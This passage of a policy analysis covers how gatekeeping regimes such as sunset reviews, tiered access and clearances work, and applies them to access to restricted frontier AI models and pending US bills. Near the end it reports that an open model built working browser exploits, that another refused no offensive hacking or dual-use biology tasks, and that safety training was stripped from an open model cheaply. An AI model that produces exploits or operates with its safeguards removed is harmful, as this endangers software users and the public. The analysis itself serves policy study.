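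The main drawback of appeals is that explaining a refusal can expose an informant or teach an attacker what officials look for. To limit this risk, the UN uses an intermediary who can question governments and tell the listed person what they need to know. Appeals are also slow. Since a 2024 reform, the Focal Point's procedure allows up to four months for gathering information and two more for dialogue.

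That reform also shows that a safeguard can be adopted without being put into practice. When Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, the Secretary-General hadn't appointed the new Focal Point, largely because the Council's permanent members disagreed. The role is also limited, since the Focal Point can write a full report but may not recommend a result.

### Scheduled reviews seldom remove anything

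A scheduled review should keep old restrictions from becoming fixed by making officials reconsider them. A sunset rule goes further by ending a restriction unless someone justifies renewing it. The best evidence on both comes from occupational licences, which are eligibility lists for jobs.

About 36 American states have passed sunset laws since the 1970s. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes how the process works in Texas. An agency evaluates itself, then the staff of a sunset commission assess its performance, its costs and whether the state needs it. The commission holds public hearings before lawmakers decide what to do with the agency.

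Thornton and Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state ended an occupational licence. In four of those cases, people soon tried to bring the licence back, and Alabama's barbers eventually succeeded. Reviewers rarely recommended ending a licence, and legislatures usually ignored those recommendations. Hawaii's auditors recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, and lawmakers kept the licences each time. About half the states that passed sunset laws later repealed or suspended them, partly because reviews took so much time.

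Licences might survive because they protect people. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) model licensing as a product of both public benefit and pressure from professional associations, and test the model on records from 1870 to 2020. The Cato Institute's *Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* reports that states generally licensed complex, risky jobs before less risky ones. Public benefit may explain why Texas kept licences for medical physicists after commission staff recommended in 2014 that the state end them. That explanation is less convincing for Maryland's foresters, whose licence survived recommendations in 1982, 1992 and 2012 to end it.

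Incumbents also fight harder to keep a licensing requirement than they did to get it. The economist William White explained this as a ratchet. When a state introduces a requirement, it usually lets existing workers stay in the occupation, so wages rise only gradually as they retire. When the state ends the requirement, new competitors can enter at once, so licence holders would lose income immediately.

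Reviews work better before a restriction exists. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* examined 494 "sunrise" reviews, in which officials in 15 states assessed proposals to regulate an occupation. About 80% of the reviews didn't recommend a licence. Legislatures declined to create 189 (69%) of the 273 licences that reviewers hadn't recommended, and created the other 84, often years later.

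The institute campaigns against licensing, but its comparison fits what Thornton and Timmons found. A legislature can follow a negative sunrise review by doing nothing, whereas it usually has to act against organised workers to follow a negative sunset review. Existing licences have also already survived one political fight, which suggests that they have stronger supporters or a better justification than proposed ones.

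States have ended licences more often since 2015. Kukaev and colleagues found 35 cases in five years, mostly through broad bills, including 20 in Rhode Island through a single budget law. Bundling many occupations together may stop each one from defending its licence separately, but some of the licences had hardly any defenders. Idaho ended its licence for people who study and preserve cemeteries after three decades in which nobody joined the licensing board or received a licence.

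Ohio made the threat of expiry more serious. Since 2019 its licensing boards have expired unless lawmakers renew them at least every six years. The Buckeye Institute (2024), which championed the law, credited the law and the institute's own recommendations with eliminating or easing 55 licences. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Occupational Licensure Review Signed into Law*, a later law eliminated 33 boards and commissions that a sunset review had found obsolete. That is more than most states managed, but removing an obsolete board doesn't show that lawmakers will end a restriction that incumbents value.

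A study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt also found that sunset laws work best when expiry is a real possibility. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, associates the laws with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. That is far too large to plausibly be the effect of reviewing state boards, and the estimate shrank considerably when they left out states without a good match. Their finding that gains faded after about five years is more plausible, because the first reviews would remove the easiest targets.

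The study's clearest success was Tennessee, where agencies' rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to Cicero Institute's *New Research*. By contrast, a microbe stays on the American pathogen list if officials do nothing at their review every two years, and they removed none for about a decade. There is strong evidence that reviews alone rarely end restrictions and modest evidence that automatic expiry ends them more often.

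Most expiry rules in the table apply to members' access, such as a laboratory's certificate or SK Hynix's yearly licence, so they don't make anyone reconsider whether to exclude outsiders.

Sunsets also have drawbacks. Each renewal gives lobbyists a date to seek favours. Legislators can also use the threat of expiry to influence an agency's agenda, as the Mercatus Center points out. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, concedes a "potential political dark side" but argues that temporary laws should be normal in some areas. For pathogens, the bigger danger is that a restriction could lapse because Congress was too busy to renew it.

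*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns 2025) proposes linking a regulation's expiry to inspectors general's reviews of whether its costs and benefits turned out as expected. Renewal would then depend more on evidence and less on lobbying. Expiry could also move a dangerous item to a lower tier instead of releasing it completely. Officials would have to justify keeping the strictest controls, but an item like anthrax would still be restricted if they failed to act.

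All of these reviews need staff. Platte Institute's *Job Licensing Reviews* reports that the Nebraska legislative committee with the most licences to review started a year later than most committees, partly because of staff changes. A review schedule can therefore fail first where there is the most to review.

### An independent gatekeeper may still refuse too often

A gatekeeper that doesn't compete with applicants has no reason to protect incumbents from them. But there is little evidence that independence by itself lets more newcomers in. A natural test would be to compare Britain's independent panel for research data with the American agencies, but the two countries' figures aren't comparable.

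Making gatekeepers partly independent can also leave access problems unsolved. The pathogen program's new inspection rules addressed a conflict of interest, but nobody had shown that this conflict kept newcomers out. At Facebook, independent academics decided which applicants got access but not what data those applicants received.

The economists Russell Sobel and John Dove studied all 50 states and found little evidence that it matters who reviews regulations, according to the John Locke Foundation. They measured the overall amount of regulation, so they could have missed a difference in fairness to newcomers.

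Independent advisers may also help by sharing the blame for a decision. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 literature review, reports that the FDA usually agrees with its outside advisory committees and is usually more cautious than they are when it disagrees. The agency and its advisers see much of the same evidence, so their agreement doesn't prove that the advisers influenced the agency. But some researchers think the committees give officials political cover for controversial decisions. A cautious official might approve an unfamiliar laboratory more readily if a respected panel had recommended it.

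A gatekeeper with nothing to gain from admitting anyone may refuse too many people. The Census Bureau was less prone to this because it needed useful research. Giving a gatekeeper reasons to care about both missed benefits and accidents may therefore be better than removing every stake it has in the decision.

### Tiers help when people can move up

Tiered access can make a cautious gatekeeper more willing to admit newcomers. In the earlier example, a gatekeeper who feared blame refused a new laboratory because the weighted harm was $5 million and the laboratory's work was worth $2 million. Suppose a supervised tier cut the chance of disaster by 80% and reduced the value of the work to $1.5 million. The weighted harm would fall to $1 million, so the gatekeeper would admit it. The laboratory could then build a record that might justify fuller access.

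Data enclaves are the best real example, but they are only moderate evidence for the controls because university money and demand also drove their growth.

Tiers help newcomers less if they get stuck at the bottom, as individuals do on Anthropic's list. A regime can then report growing membership while few members have the access that matters most. To prevent this, it would need to publish how many people move up, how long they take, and what members of each tier can do with the newest technology.

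### Statistics reveal problems but don't fix them

Published statistics should make capture harder to hide and help reviewers notice when newcomers are no longer being added to a list, but there is little evidence that statistics alone open a list. The pathogen program's membership fell despite its yearly reports, and the 2002 computer limit stayed in place after auditors criticized the evidence for it.

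Bad statistics can hide the problem, as export approval rates do when they leave out returned applications. Because the clearance system's waiting-time figures are unreliable, a manager could appear to meet a target without shortening applicants' waits.

Publishing small numbers might reveal who applied or show attackers where a gatekeeper is weakest. The American data portal reduces the first risk by publishing each request but naming the researchers only after approval. A gatekeeper for more dangerous technology could publish totals after a delay and let an independent auditor check the individual cases.

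## What the record predicts for access to frontier AI

Restrictions on any one AI model will probably be short-lived, because competitors and open models tend to catch up within about a year. The vetting will probably last much longer. Judging by the older regimes, unknown and foreign applicants will probably keep getting access later than well-known American ones. Those regimes are less useful for predicting how fast the lists will change, because none of them covered a technology that its makers replace every few months.

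### How far the older regimes transfer

Gatekeepers are often cautious because they can't undo a bad decision. This is less of a problem when an AI company runs the model on its own servers. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the company can then monitor use, limit it for each customer, and cut off anyone who misbehaves.

Making access easy to withdraw should help newcomers most, because the regulator in Carpenter's model of drug approval waits longest to approve them. Suppose a new security firm has a 90% chance of being careful and a 10% chance of being careless. Its access is worth $2 million a year if it is careful and costs $30 million a year if it is careless. If the gatekeeper can't withdraw access during the year, admitting the firm loses $1.2 million on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30). If monitoring exposes a careless firm and the gatekeeper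 withdraws its access within a month, the expected harm falls from $3 million to $250,000, and admitting the firm gains about $1.55 million on average.

Relying on the ability to withdraw access only works when harm builds up gradually. Cutting off a user doesn't recall an exploit or a virus design the model has already produced. Access to AI for biology may therefore follow the pathogen program's record more closely than access for cybersecurity does, and so far access for biology has opened more slowly. Easy withdrawal also makes members' access less secure, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

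The technologies also differ in how their spread affects the case for restricting them. Anthrax didn't become less dangerous because more laboratories learned to grow it, so officials had little reason to take it off the list. AI models are more like the computers of the 1990s, but computer makers had to persuade officials to raise the limits, whereas an AI company can admit its own customers. None of the older gatekeepers profited from each admission, so predictions about that conflict of interest have to rely on incentives and eight months of experience.

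The number of potential users also matters. The Pentagon agency that clears companies for classified work handles about 1,600 applications a year. At that rate, it would take 125 years to vet 200,000 organisations, which is at the low end of what Anthropic thinks cyber defence will need. AI companies will have to use quick, partly automated checks and rely more on controlling what members do, so data enclaves are probably their best precedent.

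### How quickly others catch up

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Open models are a more serious problem for a gatekeeper, because nobody can recall them. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that they were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The best open model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older sets of models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

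The gap in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI estimated that it has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. So the gap may have narrowed in cybersecurity while staying about the same or widening slightly overall. These estimates use different tests and models, so a change of a month or two is weak evidence of a trend.

Test scores may also make open models look more useful than they are, since developers can train for well-known tests. But GLM-5.3 has done some of the work that access restrictions are meant to control. Epoch AI reported that the model turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix gives an attacker clues. Still, Anthropic requires Red Team Access for developing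 exploits, while anyone can download GLM-5.3.

Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Better safety training might not have helped much, since Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200 of computing.

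Open models therefore limit how long access restrictions can keep any particular ability away from attackers. But a newer model is usually still restricted, so a security firm that never gets access could stay about half a year behind its competitors indefinitely, even though it eventually gets everything they had.

### Which procedures outlast the restriction

A procedure that outlasts the restricted model's lead is of little use to an applicant who wants that model. The table shows how many days of the lead would remain after each procedure if someone applied on the day of launch. Four months is AISI's shortest estimate, seven is the top of Epoch's range for cybersecurity, and twelve is the top of Anthropic's. The clearance times are ClearanceJobs' averages for contractors' employees in mid-2026.

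| Procedure | Days it takes | Left of a 4-month lead | Left of a 7-month lead | Left of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's target for Red Team applications | 14 | 108 | 199 | 351 |
| Investigation for a Top Secret clearance | 97 | 25 | 116 | 268 |
| Whole Secret clearance process | 197 | 0 | 16 | 168 |
| Whole Top Secret clearance process | 243 | 0 | 0 | 122 |
| A two-year review cycle | 730 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

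Anthropic's two-week target for reviews fits easily within a seven-month lead. Reviews are running late, but they would have to run months late to use up that lead. A clearance investigation would also fit, but the full clearance process would take most or all of the seven months.

A review every two years, like the one for the pathogen list, is too slow. The chance of a review falling within a seven-month lead over open models is only 7 in 24, or 29%. If officials could lift a restriction only at these reviews, it would last an average of 12 months after open models had caught up, so it would be obsolete for longer than it was useful.

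Slow vetting matters much less if approval carries over to new models. An applicant who spent 197 days qualifying for each model would have 16 days with it before open models caught up. If she had to qualify only once, she would get the next model at launch. Anthropic's approvals have carried over so far, while members of OpenAI's lower tier have mostly missed out on the newest models. The risk of carrying approval over is that someone vetted for a weaker model gets a more dangerous one without another check. One compromise is the British system, which accredits researchers but still requires approval for each new project.

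Government review must happen within the same lead. The 30 days in the June executive order would take up 14% of a seven-month lead and 25% of a four-month one. That seems acceptable if officials use the time to protect important systems, but a few extensions would leave trusted partners with little head start.

### What each account predicts for 2027 and 2028

The three accounts predict different things about five signs that outsiders could check.

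| Sign | Lists harden | Lists erode | Rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' share of approvals | Falls, especially in the top tiers | Rises, mostly among customers who spend a lot | Rises where anyone can apply without a sponsor |
| Time to decision | Grows for unknown applicants | Falls for valuable customers | Falls where a missed deadline has consequences |
| Criteria | Stay secret or get stricter | Loosen without evidence of lower risk | Become public where a law requires it |
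| Restrictions on older models | Remain after open models catch up | End early when a rival offers easier terms | End on a set date, or when a published test shows that others have caught up |
| Foreign users | Wait longer or stay out | Get in where there is money to be made | Get in where they can meet a published standard |

Total membership is missing from the table because the companies gain from adding members, so it will probably grow under all three accounts.

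As a rough judgement, there is about a 90% chance that an open model will match April's Mythos Preview on hacking tests by the end of 2027. Even if open models lagged by twice the top of Epoch's range, they would catch up by mid-2027. It is much less certain that companies will then relax the safeguards on their older models. They have a commercial reason to do so, since customers could switch to an open model that refuses less. But an official or executive who fears blame might still prefer to keep the safeguards, because an open model's misuse would be someone else's fault.

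Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has much commercial reason to publish refusals by tier, so there is perhaps a 30% chance that either does by the end of 2027. Without these figures, outsiders would have to survey security firms to estimate newcomers' share and waiting times. The other three signs are easier to observe.

The US government has about an even chance of publishing criteria for trusted partners by the end of 2028. In a letter released by Sen. Gillibrand's office, senators asked in August for a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework that companies and their customers could understand (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). But the administration has kept its current framework secret through months of similar complaints, and it could let the trusted-partner system fall out of use without explaining it.

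Foreign access is the best sign of whether companies or officials control who can use frontier AI. Anthropic said in June that it planned to expand much further abroad, which fits a seller's interests. Officials have tended to restrict foreign access, as with the June directive and the NIH's ban on institutions in six countries. The most likely outcome is a compromise in which organisations in allied countries get access more slowly than American ones, and those in China and Russia remain excluded whatever their individual records. There is about an 80% chance that foreign organisations will still face stricter rules than American organisations for the most powerful models at the end of 2028.

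The forecasts of wider access could prove wrong if an approved user accidentally caused a visible disaster. The gatekeeper would probably tighten the rules quickly, as earlier gatekeepers did, and unknown applicants would be hurt most, even if a famous company was responsible.

### Can so few cases support a forecast?

One objection is that five older regimes can't predict anything about AI. They also had different outcomes. Three were hard to get into, for new pathogen laboratories, foreign buyers and new defence companies respectively, while the other two, computer exports and data enclaves, opened up.

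Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of an outcome from a few past cases. If *k* of *n* cases had the outcome, the chance that the next one will is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Three of the five lists were hard for newcomers to get on, which puts the chance that a sixth will be hard at 4/7, or 57%. But one of the three, security clearances, is debatable, because individuals get clearances much more easily than new companies do. Counting clearances as open lowers the chance to 3/7, or 43%, which makes a sixth list more likely to be open than hard.

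Even this is too generous, because the rule treats the cases as comparable and independent. All five are mainly American, and several changed in response to the same wars, attacks and political fears. All five also left enough records to study, and lists kept more secret may change differently. A forecaster who relied on these cases in May 2026 would probably have expected gradual change and missed both the June shutdown and the opening of Anthropic's applications in October.

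The objection is convincing against any confident forecast that AI lists in general will harden or erode. It is weaker against narrower predictions that don't depend on counting cases. The timing calculation requires only a lead and a waiting time, and fixed costs weigh more on small firms whatever the technology. The older cases show that such effects can be large enough to matter, but not how large they will be for AI.

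Good data from 2027 could quickly outweigh all five cases. For example, if most new Red Team members were unknown firms, and these firms waited no longer than banks did, the hardening account would be wrong about the list people most expect it to fit.

### What the pending bills would change

Congress is considering three major bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises that draft.

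| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models or developers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| How the government could stop a model | Emergency order | Refuse approval for release | Block a release or issue an emergency order | Ask a federal court |
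| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Some would lapse |

These proposals mostly concern whether a company may build or release a model. As described so far, they would let the company decide who gets access to a restricted model. A small security firm that Anthropic refused would therefore gain little from them directly. They would matter more to people already on a list, who could lose access if the government stopped the model.

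The FRONTIER Act would have changed the June shutdown most clearly. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's sponsor, describes the July version, which would require the Commerce Secretary to give reasons for an emergency order and say what would end it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

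The June restrictions lasted only 18 days, so the time limits would have made no difference. The duty to state conditions would have mattered, because Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. The July version of the bill also made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still have been able to issue the June directive by giving a different reason, such as use by a foreign military. Trahan has since revised the bill, so some of these limits may change.

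The July version also put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier for continuing assessments. This should protect newcomers from some of the fixed costs that drove out small pathogen laboratories. Developers would hire their own verifiers, which could encourage leniency, but GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

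The MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A law would at least make it clearer who decides. But regulators could approve established developers faster because they know them better, as in Carpenter's model. The next company to reach the frontier, and its customers, might then wait longest.

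The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring models to meet government safety standards and letting officials limit how quickly developers increase models' capabilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promises strong oversight with due process, and rules that adapt as the technology changes. Adaptable rules would reduce the risk of the rules becoming outdated, but they would also give officials more discretion.

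Frontier AI developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. If Congress extended this liability to misuse by approved customers, companies might drop small customers. In the earlier example of a profit-seeking seller, raising the seller's share of the harm from 20% to 80% would raise the minimum profit it needs from each customer from $1,500 to $4,500. A small testing firm that brought in $3,000 would lose access even if its work was worth $20,000 to the public, while a wealthy customer with a useless product would keep access.

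Timing is the bill's biggest weakness. Emergency powers would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the President signed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. By then, open models would probably have caught up with today's restricted models and their successors. For most of the next two years, access will therefore depend mainly on company rules and executive decisions, even if Congress acts quickly.

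Anthropic's draft would make a sudden shutdown harder by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court. The court would decide without deferring to the department and would weigh the harm that blocking a model could do to its developer and users. That would have protected Anthropic's customers in June. It could also keep a dangerous model available while the court considered the case. Hashim reports a critic's complaint that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

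The draft is also the most likely of the four to produce rules that no longer fit the technology. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so stronger federal rules would need a new law, as changes to the satellite controls did. Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state laws and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

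*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) addresses eligibility more directly than any other proposal. It proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A small water utility could then argue that it performed the same function as a large one already on the list. Published criteria have done little on their own in older regimes, so the utility would also need a way to apply without a developer's backing, a deadline for the answer, and someone independent to hear its appeal.

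The Federation of American Scientists would also separate the agency that sets the tests from the people who check models against them. The NSA's director now does both. Research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would do the checking, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, although they do depend on the Defense Department. The Federation concedes that adding another assessor would take time but considers the delay manageable, since the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. If the extra step added 60 days to the 30-day review, trusted partners would wait 90 days, or 42% of a seven-month lead.
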